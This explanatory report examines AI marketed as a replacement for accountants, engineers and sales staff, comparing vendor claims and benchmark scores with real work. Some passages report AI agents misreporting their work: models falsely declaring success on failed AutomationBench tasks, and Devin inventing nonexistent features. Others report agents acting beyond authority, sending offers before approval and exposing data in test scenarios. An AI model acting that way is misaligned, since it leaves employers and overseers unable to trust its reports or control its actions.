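# AI sold as a replacement for professionals: marketing claims, benchmark scores and performance at work

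## What would it take for AI to replace a professional?

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) often use test scores to support advertising claims that it can do the work of accountants, lawyers, engineers, analysts and sales staff. These scores measure how a system performed on prepared tasks under test conditions. An employer considering replacing an accountant needs to know how well the system will handle the firm's untidy books month after month, and who will be responsible for its mistakes.

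### Models, agents and benchmarks

Nearly all of these products are built on general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that a group of governments initiated, uses the term for models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, in contrast to narrow AI, which has one function, such as playing chess or ranking search results. This breadth lets a vendor sell the same product across occupations. The model that drafts a contract clause for a law firm can also write a spreadsheet formula for a bookkeeper.

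The model is a computer program that turns an input into an output. Developers train it by running very large amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. Any ability it has with ledgers comes from training data that contained enough ledgers, textbooks and worked examples, because nobody writes the rules of double-entry bookkeeping into it. Developers then train the model further for particular kinds of work.

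On its own, a model only produces output. It can explain how to reconcile a bank account, or do the sums on figures that a user pastes in, but it cannot open the ledger. For that it needs a scaffold (some developers call it a harness), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model with a scaffold can work as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human input. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a request, such as one to open the March bank statement, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This loop repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost.

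An employer therefore buys a model and scaffold together, and a test result also reflects the two together. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reports that the best result on a set of freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, with both newer models and stronger scaffolds contributing to the increase. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers often infer how an agent will behave from the answers of the model without a scaffold, which is a strong assumption with little evidence behind it. The paper is about safety tests, but its main criticism also applies to tests of skill.

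A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare systems, since every system faces the same tasks. The rule may be a mechanical test, such as whether a program runs, or a checklist. On OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, graders compare the model's output with a professional's. The limitation is that somebody has already chosen the tasks, gathered the materials and decided what counts as a good answer, which is a fair part of a professional's work.

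### How capable the systems are

AI can already do good work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, describes testing Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026. From a single prompt, the model turned a tiny USB keyboard into a games console. It found no public instructions, so it read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, and then wrote six games. Given the goal of starting a business, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a plan that Mollick says would have impressed him coming from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business.

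Mollick judged the model to be "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning one that roughly equals most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. Mollick points out that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, because people in them do more than use a computer.

Models of the same generation look less capable when tested on an employer's own work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work, which it counts as a failed task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November test of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capability. None met the standard for an employee.

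### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a single piece of work, such as preparing the adjusting entries for March. A job is the set of tasks and duties that one person has, such as the post of accountant at a particular haulage company. An occupation is a group of similar jobs, such as accountancy.

The standard inventory of what people do in each occupation in the United States is O*NET, a government database. Its entry for accountants and auditors on O*NET OnLine lists 29 tasks. Some are what an outsider would expect, such as reconciling differences between accounts, computing taxes and processing invoices. Others are harder to imagine as work done on computer files, such as interviewing workers, inspecting cash on hand, supervising audits and conferring with company officials. The entry also describes working conditions, including how much exactness matters and how responsible accountants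 are for other people's results.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto the database's 1,016 occupations to see which kinds of work the benchmarks cover. The test tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimated that 70% of legal work is digital, so an agent could in principle attempt it, yet legal work made up 0.3% of the benchmark examples. Management was 88% digital and made up 1.4%. They attributed the skew to convenience, since benchmark builders favour work that is easy to specify and verify. A high score on an agent benchmark is therefore quite likely to reflect performance at programming, even if the product is sold as a replacement for a different profession.

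A list of tasks does not describe a job, because a firm hires for the whole bundle. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) quotes the economist Luis Garicano on this point, "The task is not the job", and separates two kinds of difficulty in work. Technical difficulty is what remains once the worker has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from the people around the work, and includes knowing whose approval it needs, what a customer may hear and when to wait. The paper tested eleven leading models as agents in simulated workplaces, where on average they passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. Benchmarks mostly supply the goal, the inputs and the authority in advance, so they mostly measure technical difficulty.

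### An accountant's month

We follow four pieces of an accountant's work at a small practice through a month. For each, we ask whether AI could do it, whether someone must check it and who is liable if it goes wrong.

The accountant's month begins with reconciliation, which means comparing a client's ledger with the bank statement and explaining every difference. This suits an agent well, since the records are digital and the goal is clear. Hong and colleagues found models stronger on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Someone should still check the result, because two errors can cancel out, and an agent can make a balance agree by putting an unexplained sum in a miscellaneous account. If a wrong figure reaches the accounts, the client will complain to the practice, which can recover from the software vendor only what its contract allows.

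When three payments have no invoice, the accountant has to chase the missing records. An agent can write the emails in seconds, but it is harder to know who holds the invoice, how much of the client's business to reveal when asking for it, and when to refer a refusal to a partner. One of the simulated workdays in *CoworkerBench*, by Barres and colleagues, posed a similar problem. An agent running GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, acted as a television programming director and had to deal with an advertiser whose show had lost its slot. In two runs out of three, it offered the advertiser replacement airtime before the sales manager had approved the offer. A check at the end of the day would come too late to prevent such an error, because the email would already have been sent. A supervisor would have to approve messages before they are sent, which takes up part of the time the agent saves.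 If a message reveals a client's confidential affairs, the accounting practice is responsible for the breach.

Later in the month the client asks whether to take money out of the company as salary or leave it in. A general-purpose model can produce a fluent and often correct memorandum on the tax treatment. But the right advice may depend on something the client has not mentioned, such as a plan to sell the business or a quarrel with a co-owner, and a good adviser asks about such things. Checking the advice is expensive because it requires someone who could have given it. Mollick had a similar problem when Fable 5.2 built a website about a course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model's confident readings of poems took no account of what Auden had said about them. The repair took minutes, but only after Mollick noticed the fault. If a tax adviser's negligence loses a client money, the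 client can sue.

The last requirement is someone to take responsibility for the work. Software can fill in every line of a tax return and draft every word of an audit opinion, but however skilled it is, an identifiable person or firm still has to accept responsibility by signing. In the United States, paid preparers must sign the tax returns they prepare and can face penalties for understating the tax without good grounds. Audit opinions must come from licensed accountants. So even if AI did most of the work, a practice would still need a person who understands that work well enough to sign.

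### Substitution and augmentation

Economists distinguish substitution, where AI does the work instead of a person, from augmentation, where AI helps a person do it. In the accountant's month, the difference depends largely on checking. If the agent reconciles the accounts and nobody reviews them, the practice has substituted AI for a person on that task. If the accountant checks the result line by line, the case is closer to augmentation, and it may not save time. Suppose a task takes H hours by hand, checking the AI's version takes C hours, and that version has a probability p of needing a repair that takes R hours. Ignoring the time needed to set up the agent, the expected saving is H − (C + pR). With a four-hour reconciliation, one hour of checking and a 30% chance of having to redo it all, the practice saves 1.8 hours on average. If checking takes three hours, it loses 0.2 hours on average.

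AI can take over a task without replacing the person who does the job. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Hong and colleagues say Epoch now partly automates that step. In the same week, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch was hiring, including designers.

Augmentation can lead to job losses. If AI lets each of ten accountants do five days' work in four, eight of them can handle the old workload, even though the AI has not taken over any one person's duties. The practice may then let two people go or take on more clients, depending on demand for its services. A vendor that promises to "replace" staff may mean any of these outcomes, and each requires different evidence.

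### From a score to a job

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page with which the company launched that model in September 2026, shows how a sales argument can run. It lists chores that the model can take over, such as filling in online forms, updating customer records and drafting summaries of research, and then points to test results. One is a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for an earlier model. These are claims about tasks. To get from there to a staffing decision, a buyer has to reason roughly as follows:

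1. The system scores high on a benchmark of professional tasks.
2. Therefore it will do good work on such tasks in deployment.
3. Therefore the job can go to the system.

Deployment means real use in an organisation, and good work there includes consistency, a tolerable cost of checking and little harm from errors.

The step from 1 to 2 assumes that the benchmark's tasks resemble the buyer's, including the ones that arrive half-specified with a document missing. It also assumes that the score measures distance from a professional standard, but Hong and colleagues observe that many benchmarks are calibrated to show progress over earlier models, and developers sometimes train towards the test. The buyer must also assume that the scaffold being sold performs like the one tested, and that an average captures what matters. A score of 90% could come from a system that always fails the same tenth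 of tasks, which the practice can keep for its staff, or from one that fails any task one time in ten, in which case somebody has to check everything. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice.

The step from 2 to 3 depends on the assumption that a job is the sum of its listed tasks, which an employer can separate and reassign without loss. But the accountant who reconciles the ledger may also be the one who notices that the client is running out of cash and raises it when they next talk. The step also depends on other staff having time for whatever the system cannot do, and on the whole arrangement, including checking and occasional serious failures, costing less than the salary. Finally, someone else must know enough to take responsibility for the accounts and sign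 them, and that person may have gained that knowledge by doing the reconciliations that the practice now gives to the agent.

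## How do vendors sell AI as a replacement for professional work?

Advertisements rarely explain how a test score supports a staffing decision. Vendors give the software a job title, put the word "Professional" above a table of scores, quote pleased customers and compare the price with a salary, leaving readers to infer that the software can replace an employee. Many vendors also say, sometimes on the same page, that they do not want to replace anybody.

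### Software with a job title

In March 2024 a start-up called Cognition launched a programming agent, Devin. Wu (2024), who runs Cognition, described it in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* as "a tireless, skilled teammate" and closed with the heading "Hire Devin". Wu's evidence was that Devin had done paid jobs from the freelance site Upwork and had resolved 13.86% of a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems that users have reported in real open-source software. The best earlier system working unaided had resolved 1.96%. This was a large advance, but Devin still failed on about six out of seven problems.

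TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reports that the developer Carl Brown examined the video of the Upwork demonstration and argued that Devin had not done the advertised job and had spent time fixing errors in its own code. The person who placed the advertisement agreed with Brown.

Devin went on general sale in December 2024 at $500 a month. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) report giving it 20 tasks from their own work and counting 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. One request was impossible because the hosting service did not support it. An engineer's duties include telling the boss when a request cannot work, but Devin spent more than a day on this one and invented features that the service did not have. The testers found no pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed. Devin now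 runs on far stronger models, so these results are out of date, but they show how far it fell short of an engineer when Cognition began calling it one.

Cognition still calls Devin the first autonomous software engineer on its home page, but it has softened the message around that title. The page also says that technology should expand human capacity, "not by replacing meaningful work". When the company raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation in May 2026, Wu said in TechCrunch's *Cognition's Scott Wu says AI coding agents shouldn't replace humans* (2026), "We've never thought about it as replacing humans." He also said in the interview that Devin "naturally owns tasks end to end". Eighteen months after the launch, Cognition reviewed Devin in the form of an employee's annual appraisal. It rated Devin as senior at understanding a body of code and junior at execution, and conceded that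 the usual grid for grading engineers did not fit. That is a good reason not to use the job title, since employers expect an engineer to have both abilities.

Vendors have since become more ambitious. *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026) describes a product that can oversee software projects for days or weeks. The consultancy McKinsey has agreed to help sell Devin to large companies, but warns that scaling such a tool "across 2,000 developers" is "a completely different thing" (Dina, 2026, *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies*).

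Other vendors also describe their products as workers or labor. DoNotPay sold a "robot lawyer". Salesforce announced the second version of its Agentforce product in December 2024 as a "digital labor" platform, a phrase that suggests employers can order more labor as they need it. Artisan, a San Francisco start-up, sells "AI employees". Buntz (2025) reports in *Controversial startup Artisan 'appoints' AI CEO in April Fool's announcement* that the company meant them to automate entire job workflows rather than single tasks.

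### The GPT-6 Astra launch page

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On the launch page, OpenAI describes the model as "handling the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". OpenAI made a broader claim in its forum announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*: "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you."

Further down the launch page is a table with the heading "Professional". It has seven rows.

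| Test | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Office workflows across several applications | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| BenchCAD | Computer-aided design | 95.9% | 84.3% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| BrowseComp | Finding information on the web | 91.5% | 90.8% (Claude Opus 5) |
| OpenScore String Quartets | Reading sheet music | 0.84 | None |
| Internal Design Tasks | OpenAI's own tasks | 50.0% | 35.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
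| Internal Data Science Tasks | OpenAI's own tasks | 40.9% | 34.7% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of general tests | 61.2 | 65.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

No row covers law or auditing. Outsiders cannot inspect the two internal sets, and very few people transcribe string quartets for a living. Three Anthropic models score higher than Astra on the composite index.

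OpenAI gives Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as 98% in the text and 97.6% in the table. Yet Astra failed more than half the office administration tasks on AutomationBench. The agent must first find out what each of those tasks involves, whereas a mathematics problem includes everything the solver needs.

According to a note under the tables, the scores "are the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting that controls how much computing a model spends on reasoning before it answers. In April 2026, the older GPT-5.4 scored 7.6% on AutomationBench at high effort, at $1.93 a task, and 1.2% with reasoning switched off, at $0.19. Because OpenAI reports the maximum, it may have used a different setting for each row. A customer who picks one setting for the whole office, or a cheap one, will probably get lower scores than the tables show.

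OpenAI also notes that it ran the tests in its research environment or through its programming interface, and that ordinary ChatGPT may give "slightly different output" because its instructions and tools differ. Such differences can change a score substantially. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Nvidia reached 100% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 by adding elaborate memory and tools to Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30% without them. Test conditions can also lower a score. OpenAI explains in a footnote that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol got 5.5% on one security test partly because of a limit on the number of steps, and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

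The size of Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench is uncertain. OpenAI's table lists Sol at 18.1%, which means Astra gained 23 points and more than doubled the score. Wade Foster, who runs Zapier, the company behind the benchmark, put Sol at 28.8% in a launch-day post that eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench* reproduces. By his figure, the gain is under 13 points. Neither account explains the difference.

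Anthropic sells its models in much the same way. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its November 2026 model, advertises the model for "the hardest knowledge work". The scores again come from the highest effort available unless labelled otherwise. Some cells in the Fable 5.2 column, including two of the cybersecurity results, are scores for Claude Mythos 5.2, a related model that Anthropic restricts to approved users, so ordinary customers don't get that performance. The page discloses this only in the labels on individual cells. Anthropic is more candid than OpenAI in one respect. It includes the Remote Labor Index, a test on real freelance projects, where Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and it recommends a cheaper model for most everyday work. It also shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

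### What AutomationBench measures

Zapier, which sells software that moves data between office applications, built *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) around the kinds of workflow its customers try to automate. The benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources, over half of them private so that developers cannot train on them. Each task gives an agent one instruction and a simulated company with customer records, inboxes, spreadsheets and calendars. The agent can search for commands and execute them, but it cannot ask anyone a question.

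An example task on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* is to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team.

1. The agent has to pick the right customer from three with nearly identical names.
2. It must convert €120,000 into dollars. The spreadsheet has two exchange rates, and only the newer one gives the correct $156,000.
3. Another sheet lists the customer as mid-market in December and as an enterprise account in January, and again the newer row counts.
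4. The rules on whom to notify are in an email that the instruction does not point to. They send enterprise deals to the executive team, and require a second message to support if the customer has a serious complaint open.
5. There is such a complaint, but it is on the record of the customer's parent company.

A program then inspects the simulated company. The right deal must be closed, two teams must have the correct details, and three other teams must have received nothing. If any of these six checks fails, the agent gets no credit. This strictness is sensible because a win notice with the wrong sum is worse than a late one. However, Astra may have completed most of the steps in many of the tasks it failed, so its 41.4% score is not the share of the work it did correctly.

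The tasks are also deliberately harder than average office work. Shepard and Salimans drew on workflows that customers had trouble setting up and on complaints about Zapier's own agents, then added decoys and hid information until the models of early 2026 struggled. On a control set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. Small models also reached roughly 80% to 100% on the hard tasks when the researchers supplied hints about which commands to use, so most of the difficulty lies in working out what needs doing. Astra's 59% failure rate therefore doesn't predict how often it would fail at a firm's ordinary administration. But the benchmark can't support the phrase "the most demanding professional work" either, because a task like closing a deal and sending two emails is less demanding than that.

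For an employer, how models failed matters more than how often. Shepard and Salimans found that 72% of the failures by Claude Opus 4.7, the top model in April, ended with the model declaring success. It passed 9.9% of tasks, so it wrongly reported about 65% of all tasks as done. If it also reported success on every task it passed, only about 13% of the tasks it reported as done were actually done. Later models pass far more often, but a buyer also needs to know how often they falsely report success, which a pass rate does not measure.

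The scores have changed quickly. In early December 2026, the top model score for each business function ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. The effort setting that produced the best results also varied. Google's Gemini 4 Neon got its best sales score at very high effort and its best operations score at low effort.

### Who the satisfied customers are

Several of the people OpenAI quotes on the launch page work for companies that sell AI products. Silas Alberti works for Cognition, which put Astra into Devin on the day of the launch. Niko Grupen works for Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, and Alex Mashrabov runs Higgsfield AI, which sells creative tools. They know the models well and can compare them in detail, but they also benefit when their customers believe the underlying model is excellent. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street, the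 closest to an ordinary employer among those quoted, says Astra's code needs less reworking before it is ready to use.

The quotations are more modest than the headline. Alberti says that Astra's test videos are easier to follow and its reports more concise. Grupen compares the model's approach with that of "a discerning lawyer", but describes an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate sales page, OpenAI quotes a vice-president of the storage company Box, who found Astra more than 10% less likely to make confidently incorrect assertions. Without the starting rate, a buyer cannot tell whether such errors occur in one document in a thousand or one in five.

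The section on science also quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI: "end of one era, start of another". Burnham may well be right about mathematics, but in Epoch's own trials, which Burnham helped to write up, the leading models could not do its staff's work to an employee's standard.

A testimonial does not show that the customer preferred the product. Anthropic publishes customer stories, including one in which Cognition's founders praise their partnership with Anthropic. Another, *Working at the frontier* (2026), features Hebbia, which builds AI research software for financial firms. Employers sometimes make bolder statements. In 2024, the payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents.

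### The "Stop hiring humans" campaign

Artisan's main product is Ava, which it calls an AI business development representative, or BDR. A human BDR is a junior salesperson who finds potential customers, contacts them and books meetings for senior colleagues. Hardly anyone noticed Artisan's first advertising slogans, such as "Be more productive". In October 2024 the company put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans". Other billboards promised that its products would not complain about work-life balance or turn up hungover, according to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*.

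The founder, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, told SFGATE (*Artisan*, 2024) that the billboards were "somewhat dystopian, but so is AI". He wanted people to photograph and share them, and they did. He said he received thousands of death threats. Senator Bernie Sanders asked how displaced workers would survive without jobs or income.

Even then, Artisan's website was much milder than the slogan. Gazetteer SF quoted it as describing AI employees that "work alongside humans to automate the majority of their work". Artisan had 35 staff and was looking for another 22, some of them in sales. When asked about this, Carmichael-Jack said the slogan "was mostly just for attention".

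Carmichael-Jack (2026) gave a fuller explanation in May 2026, in *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards*. He puts the cost of the campaign at $2 million across San Francisco and New York and calls it "a provocation". He argues that the target was a category of work: building lists, sending hundreds of near-identical emails and logging the results. "We don't automate the whole role", he writes, because talking to a stranger on the phone, listening and adjusting, still needs a person. He credits the slogan with billions of impressions and millions of dollars in annual revenue.

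Later that month the company released a new version of its product, Ava. In *Artisan launches Ava 2.0, the autonomous AI BDR built for enterprise*, Carmichael-Jack (2026) says that Ava runs "the full outbound workflow end to end" but "doesn't replace your reps". Both can be true if the reps' remaining work is phone calls, but then "AI BDR" is the wrong name, because the product leaves out the part of the job he considers most human. In August 2026 Artisan retired the slogan and advertised for its first human BDR.

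Carmichael-Jack defends the product as most vendors do, by saying that it augments staff. He writes that every customer he has watched had more people in its sales and marketing teams after a year, and that companies should get five times the output from the same staff instead of the same output from a fifth of them. Artisan's customers may have grown their teams, but he gives no figures, and growing companies are the most likely to buy sales software, so the teams might have grown anyway. The customer, not Artisan, also chooses between more output and fewer staff. He predicts that one person working with Ava will outperform most companies' entire BDR teams, which gives an employer who believes him a reason to stop hiring.

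### Payroll and the price of a task

A vendor that sells AI as labour rather than as a tool competes for payroll instead of the software budget, and payroll is far larger in most professional firms. Suppose a company has ten sales representatives, pays them $70,000 each and spends $1,000 a year on software for each, so its payroll is $700,000 and its software budget is $10,000. A vendor that persuades the company to leave one post empty can charge $35,000 a year, three and a half times the software budget, and still save the company half a salary. Devin originally cost $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, which is expensive for a programming tool but far less than an engineer's salary.

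Investors reason in the same terms. Yuan and Chen (2026), in *Cognition*, begin their case for the company with a shortage of developers and with the complaint that hiring more of them has not raised output in proportion. Carmichael-Jack makes the comparison more vividly, telling employers that they are probably paying somebody a six-figure salary to update "a CRM field". (CRM, or customer relationship management, software holds a firm's customer records.)

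The AI laboratories tend to compare hours or tasks. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can build financial reports "that could take a week of effort", but doesn't say who would need a week to build one or how long it would take to check. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the Astra launch that customers should consider "the price per task" instead of the price of computing. This is better advice, but only if the task is finished. In the April AutomationBench results, Opus 4.7 cost $1.80 per attempt and succeeded 9.9% of the time, or about $18 per success. That figure excludes the wages of the person who checks which attempts succeeded.

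### Forecasts that advertise the product

Brockman ended the same briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so by the company's own definition this was a claim about jobs. TechRepublic pointed out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of such work. Readers therefore lacked the most relevant evidence for the boldest claim, though the omission doesn't show how Astra would have scored. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, added that it remained to be seen how well the model would handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors.

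The best-known forecast came in May 2025 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Carmichael-Jack made a milder claim in AIM Research's *$25 Million Says You Shouldn't Hire Humans*, saying that Artisan did not want people to stop hiring, but that "in the long run" the slogan would "have more merit".

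The vendors reply that these are warnings. Amodei argued that the people building the technology have a duty to be honest about what is coming, and Carmichael-Jack couples his prediction with calls for a generous universal income and a shorter working week. Their sincerity is plausible, and a company that expected mass job losses and kept quiet would deserve more criticism. But a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement. An employer who hears from an AI vendor that half of junior posts will soon disappear learns that competitors may be about to cut their costs. The vendor's motive does not determine whether the forecast is right. Amodei's forecast at least includes a number and a deadline, so anyone will be able to check it by May 2030.

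### The small print

Vendors claim less when they explain what the customer must do. A week after the launch, OpenAI told businesses that Astra was for "all the work businesses need to get done" and could start "from day one". Further down the same page, it described some sensible precautions. Access for large organisations was off by default, and administrators could limit the model to approved websites and applications and require a person's approval before consequential actions.

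OpenAI also reported there that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's hardest business scenarios, which include exposing confidential information and deleting data. The launch tables give the rates as 2.4% for Astra and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the test cases to provoke misbehaviour, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower, but for a firm that handles clients' secrets, the remaining 2.4% matters more than the improvement.

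OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 told users not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice, and to check its accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. Its usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from providing tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. At the Astra launch, OpenAI showed the model filling in a draft tax return from an employee's wage statement. Under terms like these, a tax practice that sent the draft to a client without reading it would be responsible for any errors.

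## How do benchmarks compare AI with professionals on single tasks?

Some benchmarks give an AI and a professional the same task, then ask another person in that occupation which result is better. GDPval, which OpenAI built in 2025, works this way. Other benchmarks check the AI's work against a list of requirements. Scores on both kinds have risen sharply, and in one small trial a model did far better than the accountants who attempted the same tasks.

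### How GDPval works

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP, including finance, manufacturing and government. Within each sector they picked the occupations that earn the most in total wages, provided that the work is mostly done on a computer. They had an AI model label each task that O*NET lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with important and frequent tasks weighted more heavily. The 44 occupations they selected together earn about $3 trillion a year.

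OpenAI then recruited people from those occupations to write the tasks. They had 14 years' experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished work a professional produced in response. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220, five for each occupation. The experts estimated that half of the public tasks would take a professional five hours or more, and that the longest would take 100 hours.

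Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of the tasks, which is to draw a stage plan for a touring band. The model plays the sound technician and must show every microphone, monitor and amplifier on one page, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The request is several hundred words long and includes details such as the position of the drummer's monitor, at about 10 o'clock. A real technician would have to get much of this information from the band, but the model receives it in writing.

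For each comparison, a grader from the professional's occupation sees the request, the files and two unlabelled results, one from the professional and one from the model. The grader picks the better result or calls a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. In the first round, each model attempted every public task three times and three graders judged each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders could sometimes guess which result came from a model, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

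Vendors usually quote the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders rate the AI's output as good as or better than the professional's. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also reports a plain win rate. The difference matters because a model exactly as good as the professional has a win-or-tie rate above 50% whenever there are ties. For example, if graders call a tie in 20% of comparisons, each side wins 40%, so both have a win-or-tie rate of 60%.

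### GDPval scores since 2025

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. Its lead came partly from its document formatting and slide layouts, which graders liked, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025. In April 2026, little more than half a year after the first results, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* put GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%.

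Small gaps between models mean little on this test. GPT-5.5 Pro, the premium version, scored 82.3%, slightly less than the ordinary GPT-5.5. If OpenAI used the 220 public tasks, chance in the selection of tasks could move a score by up to five points either way.

OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September, as TechRepublic noted. The announcement opened with results in research mathematics, puzzles and computer security. A test that compares models with professionals becomes less useful for ranking the models once several of them win or tie most of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested that strong models could eventually replace the human baseline.

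Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses the GDPval tasks to compare models only with each other. It compares their results in pairs and calculates Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, just ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). The margin of error is about 26 points, so the ratings don't show which of the three is best. An employer cannot tell from these ratings whether any of the models would beat a professional, because the scale is anchored to another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. The data company Mercor runs a third version, described in its *Benchmarking methodology*, which uses 213 of the tasks and an AI judge in place of the experts. A buyer who sees "GDPval" in an advertisement therefore needs to know which version it refers to and who did the grading.

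### Disagreement and serious errors

Professionals often disagree about which of two pieces of work is better. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement between human graders averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked winners by tossing coins.

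Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also trained an AI judge, which agreed with the human graders 66% of the time on average. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so the AI judge's margin over a coin toss was about a quarter smaller (16 points rather than 21). The judge, itself based on GPT-5, did worse on the output of capable OpenAI models, and the paper cites earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Human graders, too, agreed most on the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, so graders of today's models may well disagree more than those of 2025 did.

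A win-or-tie rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. OpenAI asked more experts to review the work on which GPT-5 had lost. They rated about half of it acceptable but weaker than the professional's, roughly 26% unfit for use and another 3% catastrophic. The catastrophic category covered harmful or dangerously wrong work, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In the remaining 23% of ratings, the second expert preferred the model's version.

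GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, and experts re-examined only those losses. Based on their ratings, roughly one in six of GPT-5's pieces of work was unfit for use or worse, and nearly 2% were catastrophic. The true shares could be higher, because a polished report that won its comparison despite a dangerous error would not be counted. GPT-5 is now an old model, and its successors lose far less often, but a buyer would need the same breakdown for a current model to know whether catastrophic errors have become rarer at the same pace.

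Some losses had trivial causes. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, which disappeared when the researchers told the model to convert its pages to images and look at them. The longer instructions raised its win rate by five percentage points. GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times faster than a professional, but the process was only 1.1 to 1.4 times faster once Patwardhan and colleagues included the time an expert would need to review its work and redo the failures.

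According to the paper, GDPval's tasks involve no talking to other people, no proprietary software and no private personal data, and none depends heavily on unwritten knowledge that people pick up on the job. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) narrowed the abstract's description from economically valuable tasks to economically valuable "knowledge-work tasks" when the paper appeared at a machine-learning conference.

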